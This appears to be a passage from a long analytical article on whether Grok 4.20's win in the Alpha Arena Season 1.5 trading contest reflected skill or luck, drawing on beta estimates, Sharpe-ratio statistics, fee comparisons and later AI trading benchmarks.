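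Timing mattered much more at 20 times leverage, where a fall of 2.6 per cent was enough for liquidation. Traders with the same opinion of the market could have had very different results by buying the Nasdaq-100 a day or less apart. One who bought during the early surge on 20 November would have been liquidated the same day. One who bought at the close on 19 November would have been 0.2 percentage points from liquidation by the evening of the 20th, and the further dip on the 21st would probably have liquidated the position. One who bought at the close on 20 November would have gained about 125 per cent of the money put up by 3 December.

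The benchmark for Grok also depends on the starting date. From the close on 20 November, the season's first day, the Composite rose 6.2 per cent, and nine times that is 56 per cent. If Nof1 carried over the balances from the test week, the comparison covers three weeks in which the S&P 500 barely moved, and Grok's 12 per cent looks much better.

A rising market does not explain why the other models did so badly, since they could all have bought the same index. There is also no good evidence that Grok was mostly long. Its recorded trades include long positions in Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet and short positions in Tesla and the index.

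### A beta from four weekly figures

Lu tried to measure Grok's market exposure by comparing its weekly returns with those of the S&P 500. The data for the New Baseline account are below.

| Week ending | Grok 4.20 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | +4.1% | −3.3% |
| 26 November | −8.5% | +2.8% |
| 3 December | +17.8% | +0.5% |
| 10 December | −8.1% | −0.2% |

The calculation gives a beta of −1.44, which Lu reads as a sign of high market exposure, mostly in the opposite direction to the market. But the standard error of the estimate, the typical size of its sampling error, is 3.34. With only four points, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side:

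−1.44 ± 4.30 × 3.34 = −15.8 to +12.9

These data are therefore consistent with an account that was heavily short, heavily long or not exposed to the market at all. Leaving out the week to 26 November changes the estimate from −1.44 to +1.32. For Monk Mode, Lu calculates a beta of −0.51 and interprets it as a conservative style that profited from a falling market, but the interval for that beta runs from −5.3 to +4.3.

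Only two of the four weeks belong to the official season. A single beta also assumes constant exposure, but these models could switch from long to short within minutes. The estimate of alpha is uncertain too, because it depends on beta. A market rise of 3.1 per cent would have added about 9 percentage points to Grok's return if its true beta was 3, and subtracted about 9 if it was −3.

### Four of the top six places

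The better argument for skill is that Grok did well in all four modes. On the leaderboard that Gairola reported in January, its accounts held four of the top six places among 32. There are 906,192 ways to choose six accounts from 32, and 378 of them include all four accounts of a given model. If the order were random, the chance that any of the eight models would achieve this is

8 × 378 / 906,192 = 0.33%

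or about one in 300. That would be strong evidence if the assumptions held.

People chose the test after seeing the result. They focused on Grok's four of the top six places because the leaderboard showed that once trading had stopped, about nine days after the official close. On the undated leaderboard that Voloskovets described, Grok held first, fourth, fifth and seventh place. The chance of some model taking four of the top seven places is 0.8 per cent. Rankings also don't show how large the differences were. In Smith's figures, the accounts in fourth to sixth place had each gained less than 4 per cent, and they ranked that high because nearly all the others had lost money.

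The modes also differed in difficulty. Most Monk Mode accounts lost far less than the same models' New Baseline accounts, so it is wrong to compare Grok's results with a random order of all 32 accounts, and fairer to rank the eight models within each mode. By 12 December Grok was first in two modes and second in the other two. If the rankings within each mode were random, a given model would have a 1 in 256 chance, or (2/8)⁴, of finishing in the top two in all four. The chance that at least one of the eight models would do so is about 3 per cent, nearly ten times the original figure.

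Both calculations also assume that a model's four accounts were independent, but the accounts were not. A model that happened to favour a stock that rose could easily have bought it in all four modes, so one lucky opinion would produce four good results. If each model's four accounts had identical returns, one model would take the top four places every time, even without skill. If the correlation between a model's accounts was 0.5 and returns were equally variable in every mode, the one-in-300 chance rises to roughly one in eight, by an approximate calculation.

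The real correlation between the accounts is unknown. Grok's New Baseline and Monk Mode accounts both lost money in the week to 26 November and both gained in the next, then moved in opposite directions. DeepSeek's accounts in the same modes finished more than $5,700 apart. These examples suggest that the accounts were far from identical, so the ranking still provides some evidence. It is better evidence that Grok traded differently from its rivals than that it could predict prices.

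### Trading less

Grok 4.20 clearly differed from the other models in trading sparingly and paying low fees. The table compares it with the average of the six other models in Lu's data.

| | New Baseline | Monk Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, fees | $966 | $298 |
| Average of the other six, fees | $1,598 | $1,049 |
| Grok's saving | $632 | $751 |
| Grok's lead in final account value | $4,853 | $1,242 |
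| Share of the lead due to lower fees | 13% | 60% |

In Monk Mode, lower fees explain most of Grok's lead over the average rival. In New Baseline they explain much less, because the other models also lost heavily on their trades. Grok probably saved more than the difference in fees in both modes, because the fee totals leave out the gap between buying and selling prices. A trader who wants an order filled at once buys at the higher of two quoted prices and sells at the lower. If Kimi's New Baseline account lost 0.03 per cent to this gap on its roughly $2.3 million of trading, that cost it another $690.

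Low turnover is an advantage that would probably help in the next contest too, but it requires no forecasting skill. A trader who chose positions at random would also keep more money by trading less often. Forecasting skill would have to show up in profit before fees, which for Grok was $1,014 in New Baseline and $664 in Monk Mode by 12 December. With positions of four times the account, the standard deviation of returns over those 22 trading days is about 23 per cent, so gains of 10 and 7 per cent are well within the range of chance.

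The extra trading after 3 December is a small further test of Grok's skill, because Grok had already won when that trading began. Its accounts lost an average of 1.7 per cent in the nine days or so after the close, although Smith wrote that the model "kept winning". Over the same days, the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.1 per cent and DeepSeek's New Baseline account lost 37 per cent. One would expect Grok's result from a more restrained trader with no special ability to forecast, but seven trading days are too few to rule out such an ability.

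### How long a record would have to be

The usual test of a trading record is the t-statistic, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard error. Without skill, a value beyond 2 in either direction occurs about one time in 20. The t-statistic is closely related to the Sharpe ratio:

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good for a professional, would need four years to reach an expected t of 2. Even then, about half of such traders would fall short through bad luck. An 80 per cent chance of passing would require nearly eight years of returns. Over two weeks, the same trader's expected t is 0.2. A trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10 to reach an expected t of 2 in that time.

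The economist Andrew Lo set out the mathematics behind this in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (2002). If returns are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio calculated from n returns is

standard error = √[(1 + SR²/2) / n]

where SR is the ratio for a single period, such as a week. Grok's New Baseline account had an average weekly return of 1.3 per cent and a standard deviation of 12.5 per cent, which gives a weekly ratio of 0.11. With four weeks, the standard error is 0.50, almost five times the estimate. If 0.11 were the true ratio, the account would need nearly seven years of trading to reach a t of 2.

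Lo also showed that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by the square root of 12 gives the correct annual ratio only in special cases, because returns in one month may be related to those in the next. A later formula, in slides from the finance society QWAFAFEW (2017), doesn't assume normally distributed returns and gives a wider margin of error for strategies prone to rare, severe losses. Leveraged trading often produces such losses, and a short record may not contain any. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) uses the same ideas to tabulate the lowest ratio that would be statistically significant over a given period.

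Two weeks is too short even by a less demanding standard. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the minimum track record length, the time needed to distinguish a given Sharpe ratio from zero. In a test only for positive skill, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, a ratio of 1 needs about 2.7 years. ThinkAdvisor reported that Jim Moran, who writes about AI trading contests on his blog Flat Circle, also considers most of them too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

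### Allowing for the number of attempts

These tests assume that someone chose the trader before seeing the results. For a winner picked from many entrants, the bar has to be higher. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado replace the usual comparison with zero by a comparison with the best ratio that luck would produce in N attempts. The usual approximation is

expected best ≈ s × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718N))]

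where s is the standard deviation of the ratios across attempts and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 32 attempts it gives 2.10 standard deviations, close to the exact 2.07. Over two weeks, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 5.1. The luckiest of 32 unskilled accounts would therefore show a ratio of nearly 11, and the luckiest of eight a little over 7.

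N should count only independent attempts, which can be far fewer than the total number of attempts. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 related trials into nine independent ones. Its strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.09, below the benchmark of 0.11 for the best lucky result, and the probability that the true ratio was above the benchmark was 40 per cent. For Season 1.5, N is between eight, the number of models, and 32, the number of accounts. That range is public, whereas a developer who tests strategies in private can discard the failures.

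A result selected for its success can shrink on new data even when the sample is large, as Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*. They trained a language model to read company news and judge how the share price would respond, then measured the correlation between its judgements and the day's price moves. In the last quarter of 2025, which they used to make their final selection, the correlation was 0.065, with a t-statistic of 3.6. They then fixed their analysis plan before looking at prices from January to July 2026. On those prices, the correlation fell to 0.020 and the t-statistic to 1.7. Trading rules chosen on the earlier data had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 but failed on the new data. The test covered 13,748 cases of news from before the market opened, a much larger sample than the one behind Grok's win.

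The same experiment is a reason to doubt that reading the news was enough to make money in Season 1.5. Three commercial models' judgements of the news matched the overnight price move but did not predict price moves after the market opened, when an ordinary trader could first act on them. Contracts on Hyperliquid trade through the night, so Alpha Arena's models could have profited from the news earlier, but only if it reached them before the contract price moved.

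### What fuller records could separate

Data that already exist or could be reconstructed could separate some of these explanations. Complete trade records would give the fees, position sizes and direction of every bet, which would show how much of Grok's profit came from the market's rise. A simulation like Ross's could then give random traders Grok's position sizes and number of trades and count how often they finished with at least $14,673.

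Daily account values would make the estimate of beta much more precise. If Grok's New Baseline account typically moved 5.6 per cent a day, 22 daily returns would narrow the confidence interval for beta from about 14 either side to about 2. The estimate of alpha would improve much less. Over the same 22 days, chance alone would move the account by about 26 per cent in either direction, even with the market's contribution removed exactly. A true edge of 5 or 10 per cent a month would be too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting it would take a much longer contest, or many runs of the same model over the same weeks.

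## What later contests and controlled tests found, 2026

Researchers had set up several other live benchmarks by the end of 2025, including Agent Market Arena and LiveTradeBench. Agent Market Arena compared four agent designs in cryptocurrency and stock markets, running them on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One was a plain single agent, two had different risk tolerances, and one reasoned from memories of earlier trades. The designs traded very differently, and the choice of design affected the results more than the choice of model. Alpha Arena gave all its models the same harness in each mode, so its ranking may partly reflect how well each model suited that harness.

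LiveTradeBench let models trade on live prices and news for 50 days, more than three times as long as Season 1.5. But as Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, nobody can repeat the test over those same 50 days, even to evaluate a model released later.

### Flat Circle's count of 11 contests

By May 2026, Moran's blog Flat Circle had tracked 11 AI trading contests, according to ThinkAdvisor. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The median is the better guide because, with enough entrants, at least one will nearly always make a profit. If each of eight models had only a 30 per cent chance of a profit, independently of the others, the chance of at least one profitable model would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent.

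The count measures profit, but a profitable model can still trail an index, and one that loses money in a falling market can still beat it. Many of the organisers were individuals or startups with other products to promote.

Recall, another contest organiser, reported a similar result in its newsletter, *In the Arena*. It ran 14 model instances in a real-money competition on a single asset and concluded that leading models were not ready to trade unsupervised. Some seemed able to recognise a coming crash but could not exploit opportunities.

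Azhang, who runs the contest, told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and that they need a sophisticated harness and data platform even to have a chance. He thinks they are good at research and at choosing tools, but do not know how much weight to give analyst ratings, trades by company insiders or a change in market mood. His company, Nof1, makes software for building trading agents, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but the losses in both seasons are consistent with it.

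Moran thinks the contests put models at a disadvantage because they have little access to proprietary research and trade on worse terms than a large fund would. He expects the same agent to do better inside a top hedge fund. That is plausible, but good data and cheap trading would help almost any strategy, so a better result there would not by itself show that the model had skill.

Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, had seen no trading bot with a lasting edge. He thinks this is partly because quantitative funds do not publish their practical methods, so models cannot learn them from training text. In his post *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, he predicts that any success will also stay hidden, because outsiders who find a working strategy will soon learn that trading on it pays better than attracting followers. He also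 thinks hedge funds are almost certainly already using language models to speed up their research.

Public contests may well miss the best systems for this reason. But outsiders would hear nothing whether or not such systems exist, so the silence is not evidence that they do. The argument also has little bearing on Grok 4.20, because Musk publicised its win.

Models have done better on narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, economic data and up to ten web searches, and asks them to predict earnings. ChatGPT got the direction of earnings estimates right 68 per cent of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result up to then. But a correct forecast makes money only if the share price does not already reflect it, so predicting earnings well is not enough to trade successfully.

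### Currency trading at the University of Hong Kong

In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong's business school began testing ten models in foreign exchange. Each started with $100,000 and had the same live data, tools and leverage settings. They could trade major currency pairs, a US stock index and precious metals, and the researchers did not prescribe a strategy. After six weeks, Alibaba's Qwen was up 9.9 per cent and DeepSeek was down 15.1 per cent, according to the school's *Testing AI in the Real World*.

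xAI's entrant was Grok 4.1 Fast, not Grok 4.20. The school names Qwen, Kimi and ByteDance's Seed as the best performers, puts GLM and GPT near break-even, and lists DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude as the heavier losers. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, group them in the same way. Grok is in none of these groups, which suggests that it finished somewhere between fourth and seventh.

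Grok traded the least, making only about 200 trades, while DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000. An xAI model had again traded sparingly, this time in a different market, but it did not win. Qwen and Kimi did better than Grok with between 500 and 800 trades each.

Six weeks with one run per model is a small sample, and the school warns against treating it as a measure of long-term ability. The results also differ from those of Alpha Arena. An earlier Qwen model won the first season, then lost money in all four of its Season 1.5 accounts. DeepSeek placed second in the first season but last in Hong Kong. The versions, assets and rules all changed between these contests, but a developer's success in one did not reliably predict success in the next.

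### Grok 4.20 in LiveMACE

Grok 4.20 itself traded in another test over some of the same weeks, from 13 April to 13 May 2026. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated accounts of $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks at live prices. Every four hours, each model could gather information, reason about it and place any number of trades. Positions carried over between sessions.

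The researchers ran each model in five set-ups. The base version had a fixed set of tools, including a news search and a place to run code. The other four each added either a catalogue of about 300 tools, a lasting memory, a hierarchy of trading rules, or a team of specialised agents under a manager. The table gives returns over the 30 days.

| Model | Base | More tools | Memory | Rules | Team of agents |
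|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.73% | 1.99% | 5.74% | 5.90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 7.09% | 1.78% | 5.77% | 3.60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.46% | – | 2.14% | 3.50% | 6.03% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 2.55% | 0.33% | 4.42% | 2.44% |
| Grok 4.20 | −2.07% | 7.79% | 0.84% | 3.09% | – |

Grok ranked last of five models in the base and rules set-ups, fourth of five with memory, and first of four with more tools. Its returns across the four set-ups averaged 2.4 per cent, while the three other models that completed all four averaged between 3.5 and 4.2 per cent. As in Season 1.5, most of Grok's profit came from one account. Here, the account with more tools contributed 81 per cent of the combined gain.

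That one first place is hard to credit to good use of the tools. Zhao and colleagues had another language model grade each session from 0 to 1 on whether the agent chose relevant tools, used them efficiently, gathered enough information and based its reasoning on what it found. They combined the average of those grades with three measures taken from the records:

tool score = 0.55 × average grade + 0.20 × relevance of the extra tools found + 0.15 × share of valid calls + 0.10 × share of calls to tools that exist

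Grok's weighted score is 0.55 × 0.725 + 0.20 × 0.805 + 0.15 × 0.666 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.76, the lowest of the four models, although it made the largest profit. A third of its tool calls had invalid inputs, returned nothing useful or needlessly repeated an earlier call.

Grok did better in the memory test. It stored only 12 lessons, compared with Gemini's 93, but scored highest for looking them up at the right time and acting on them. Its account's largest fall was 1.0 per cent with memory and 4.3 per cent without it, and a loss of 2.07 per cent became a small gain. This is one pair of accounts, so chance could explain the improvement. Qwen's return fell from 6.83 to 0.33 per cent when memory was added.

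Zhao and colleagues argue that process scores measure ability better than returns do, partly because they are more stable. In the set-up with more tools, pairs of models swapped places 21 times in the daily ranking by return and never in the ranking by tool score. But a stable score is not necessarily meaningful, since a model with a consistent habit will score consistently whether or not the habit helps an investor. The finding is more useful as a warning about returns, because the leader on one day was often not the leader a week later.

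The test had no repeat runs, and two results are missing. A simulator fault ruined Gemini's run with more tools. The account display lagged behind its trades, so Gemini placed one order several times as if it had not gone through. Trading in a simulated account is also easier in some ways than trading in a real market. Grok 4.20's poor average is therefore weak evidence that it trades badly, but it did not repeat its Season 1.5 lead in the only later test covered here that included it.

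### Writing strategies in Quant-Arena

A model can also write a program that does the trading. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models detailed order and trade records for 3,042 mainland Chinese shares and had each write code that scored the shares every day. Each model could test up to five versions on 2022 and 2023, then had to submit one final version for 2024, whose data it had not seen during the research. The evaluator bought equal amounts of the 75 highest-scoring shares, allowing for trading costs.

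The researchers tested each model at every level of reasoning effort it offered, for a total of 38 runs with feedback. Only 13 made money in 2024, when an equal investment in all the shares would have returned 17.1 per cent before costs. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and effort | Score out of 100 | Return in 2024 | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, very high | 51.3 | 10.7% | 6.8% |
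| GPT-6 Sol, very high | 51.1 | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 49.8 | 18.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 44.3 | 4.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 30.2 | −29.4% | 44.1% |

Only one of the 38 runs beat the market, that of GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, and it did so by a little over one percentage point. This is little evidence of skill. Qian and colleagues write that no model beat the market, which is true if only each model's highest-scoring run is counted. The market figure leaves out costs, which puts the models at a slight disadvantage, but costs cannot explain a typical gap of 15 or 20 points.

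GPT-6 Astra had the highest score mainly because its final strategy had a rule for when to stay out of the market. The first three versions had no such rule. After losing money in both research years, it added a rule to buy only when the typical share had risen over both the last five and the last 20 trading days. The final version held cash on 75 per cent of days. It avoided a fall of almost 30 per cent at the start of 2024, but also missed most of the recovery.

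Most of the models had some ability to rank shares, but the evaluator bought only the shares at the top of their lists. For six of the nine models, shares in the second or third tenth of the ranking did better than those in the first. A model's average ranking accuracy was almost unrelated to its profit, with a rank correlation of 0.09 across the 38 runs.

More thinking did not reliably help either, as six of the nine models scored best below their highest effort setting. Feedback from earlier versions raised every model's score compared with a single attempt, but raised the 2024 return of only four.

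The test covers one market and one final year, and none of the nine models was a Grok model. Hiding the 2024 data could not remove what the models had learned about that year in training. If anything, that knowledge should have helped them, so their failure to beat the market is more telling. Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark, has an interest in the comparison because it lists its own strategy on the public leaderboard.

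### Repeated runs and the split between exposure and alpha

Wang's study, from November 2026, addresses the problems of Season 1.5 most directly, although it too leaves out Grok. It uses backtests, which allow repeated runs, with unusually careful safeguards against leaking future data to the models. Six models traded through three periods: a rising market from January to 11 November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

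After every fifth trading day, the model received details of its portfolio, along with prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines for each of 56 large US companies. It started with $100,000, could hold at most ten stocks and could not borrow or sell short. Orders went through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included.

The timing of news greatly affects the results of such a test. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for a day after good company results and shorts it after bad ones. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so an announcement at 16:05 counts as known at that day's 16:00 close. Tested this way on 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade. When Wang released each headline at its minute of publication and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07 per cent.

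To check for other leaks, Wang's program replays a model's recorded answers in a market whose prices and news are random after a chosen day. The model's inputs before that day should not change. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught them all, as long as the model made a decision on the chosen day.

Models might have memorized what happened in 2020 and 2022, so Wang ran each period with real company names and with disguised ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, could recall how individual shares had moved in 2022, but this did not improve its forecasts. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Real names mainly led the models to hold more shares.

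#### How far apart two runs finish

Wang carried out 91 runs. Pairs of runs that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets chance elements of a test such as the disguised names, finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Even repeats with the same seed differed by 5.4 points, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Small changes to the code between some runs may also have contributed.

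If results are normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. Two models with three runs each would then need averages about

2 × 4.6 × √(2/3) = 7.5 points

apart before the gap was clearly larger than chance. Season 1.5 had one run per model in each mode. It was much shorter, but its models traded far more often and with several times their own money, so the gap between repeat runs could easily have been larger.

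#### Where the returns came from

To separate skill from exposure, Wang compared each run's daily returns with four factors, which are returns that anyone could earn by holding a broad group of shares:

return − interest = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The market factor is the return of the S&P 500 minus the short-term interest rate. Size is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500, and growth is the return of the Nasdaq-100 minus that of the S&P 500. Momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each b is the beta for one factor, so the method extends the single-beta calculation to account for three more ways to do well without skill in choosing individual shares.

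The table gives each model's average return with disguised names, along with the S&P 500 and a simple trend-following rule.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
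| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend following | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

All six models beat the S&P 500 in 2022 by keeping an average of only 44 per cent of their money in shares. The same caution reduced their returns in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index in 2020 by favouring growth companies, which did well that year.

No run had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the four factors made up 78 per cent of the sum of the absolute values of the return's components. A single run is a weak test because, with about a year of data, the typical standard error of alpha was 7.2 per cent a year, so a real edge of 5 per cent would usually go undetected. The more informative average over all 91 runs was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to +0.1. This makes a sizeable positive edge across the group unlikely, though one model could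 still have a small one.

Wang also tested the 9,101 individual purchases and sales by replacing the company in each with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeating this 1,000 times. A run with no skill should rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the models' runs ranked at the 54th. The shares the models sold beat the S&P 500 by 0.32 per cent over the next five days, so the models tended to sell too early.

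#### News, rules and borrowing

The five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive news, but their news scores had almost no relation to returns over the following week. Two of them then traded without headlines and with headlines about the wrong companies, and neither change measurably affected their returns. These results cast some doubt on how much the news feed could have helped in Season 1.5. But Alpha Arena's models could trade much sooner after an announcement, and Wang found that prices moved measurably within the first hour.

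Instructions had a much clearer effect than news. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 per cent in cash when the market looked uncertain cut its average shareholding by 30 percentage points and its largest fall by 9. A set of four risk rules that included this one raised its return by 12.6 points in 2022 but lowered it by 25.5 points in 2020, when the model missed the rebound. None of the rules helped it choose better shares. Caution may also explain Monk Mode's smaller losses. It helps when a model's trades are losing money, but can greatly reduce returns when they are not.

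In a separate set of 54 runs on nine shares and index funds, Wang let three models sell short or borrow up to the amount of their own capital. None borrowed money. Leverage in Alpha Arena averaged around nine times, which suggests that the heavy borrowing there came from the contest's prompts and rules rather than from a general tendency in language models.

In the 2020 crash, the models sold late and were even slower to buy again, which resembles what Recall had noticed. On average, they had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14 per cent at its lowest point and only 42 per cent by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

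Wang's agents were simpler than many trading systems. They made one decision a week, with no tools or long memory, and used small to mid-sized models. The three Claude models were run with only one seed per period. The 56 companies are today's largest, so the sample is biased towards firms that did well. A more capable model or an agent with better data might do better. Wang advises having the people who build an agent supply the edge and the model carry out their rules.

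### Nof1's funding and the plan for Season 2

Nof1 used its models' losses to argue for building something better. In May 2026, SUI Group, a listed company that holds the cryptocurrency Sui, announced that it and the London hedge fund Karatage had led a $15 million investment in the startup. SUI Group put in $3 million. Karatage's co-founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer.

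SUI Group said the contests had confirmed Nof1's belief that models need special training and infrastructure to trade well. General models did badly under Nof1's conditions, but their losses are not evidence that specially trained models would do well.

Nof1's main business is a system that lets retail traders build AI agents for their own strategies, according to ThinkAdvisor. SUI Group describes a consumer platform, planned for after Season 2, with agents that write trading code. It also hopes to use Nof1's models to earn returns on its own holdings. Sina reports that Nof1's longer-term aim is to train agents in real markets, much as DeepMind used games, although mistakes in real markets lose money.

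Accounts of Season 2 agree that the models will have new abilities, such as web search, but differ on who will compete. ThinkAdvisor describes another contest between AI models, while SUI Group says that Nof1 will develop its own model. Sina partly reconciles the two, reporting that the field will no longer consist only of outside models and that the main purpose will be to test Nof1's own. If so, Nof1 would be both organiser and competitor, with a product to sell afterwards, and independent access to the full records would matter even more than it did in Season 1.5.

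Season 2 had not begun by 27 November 2026, when Sina's article appeared, almost a year after Grok 4.20's win.
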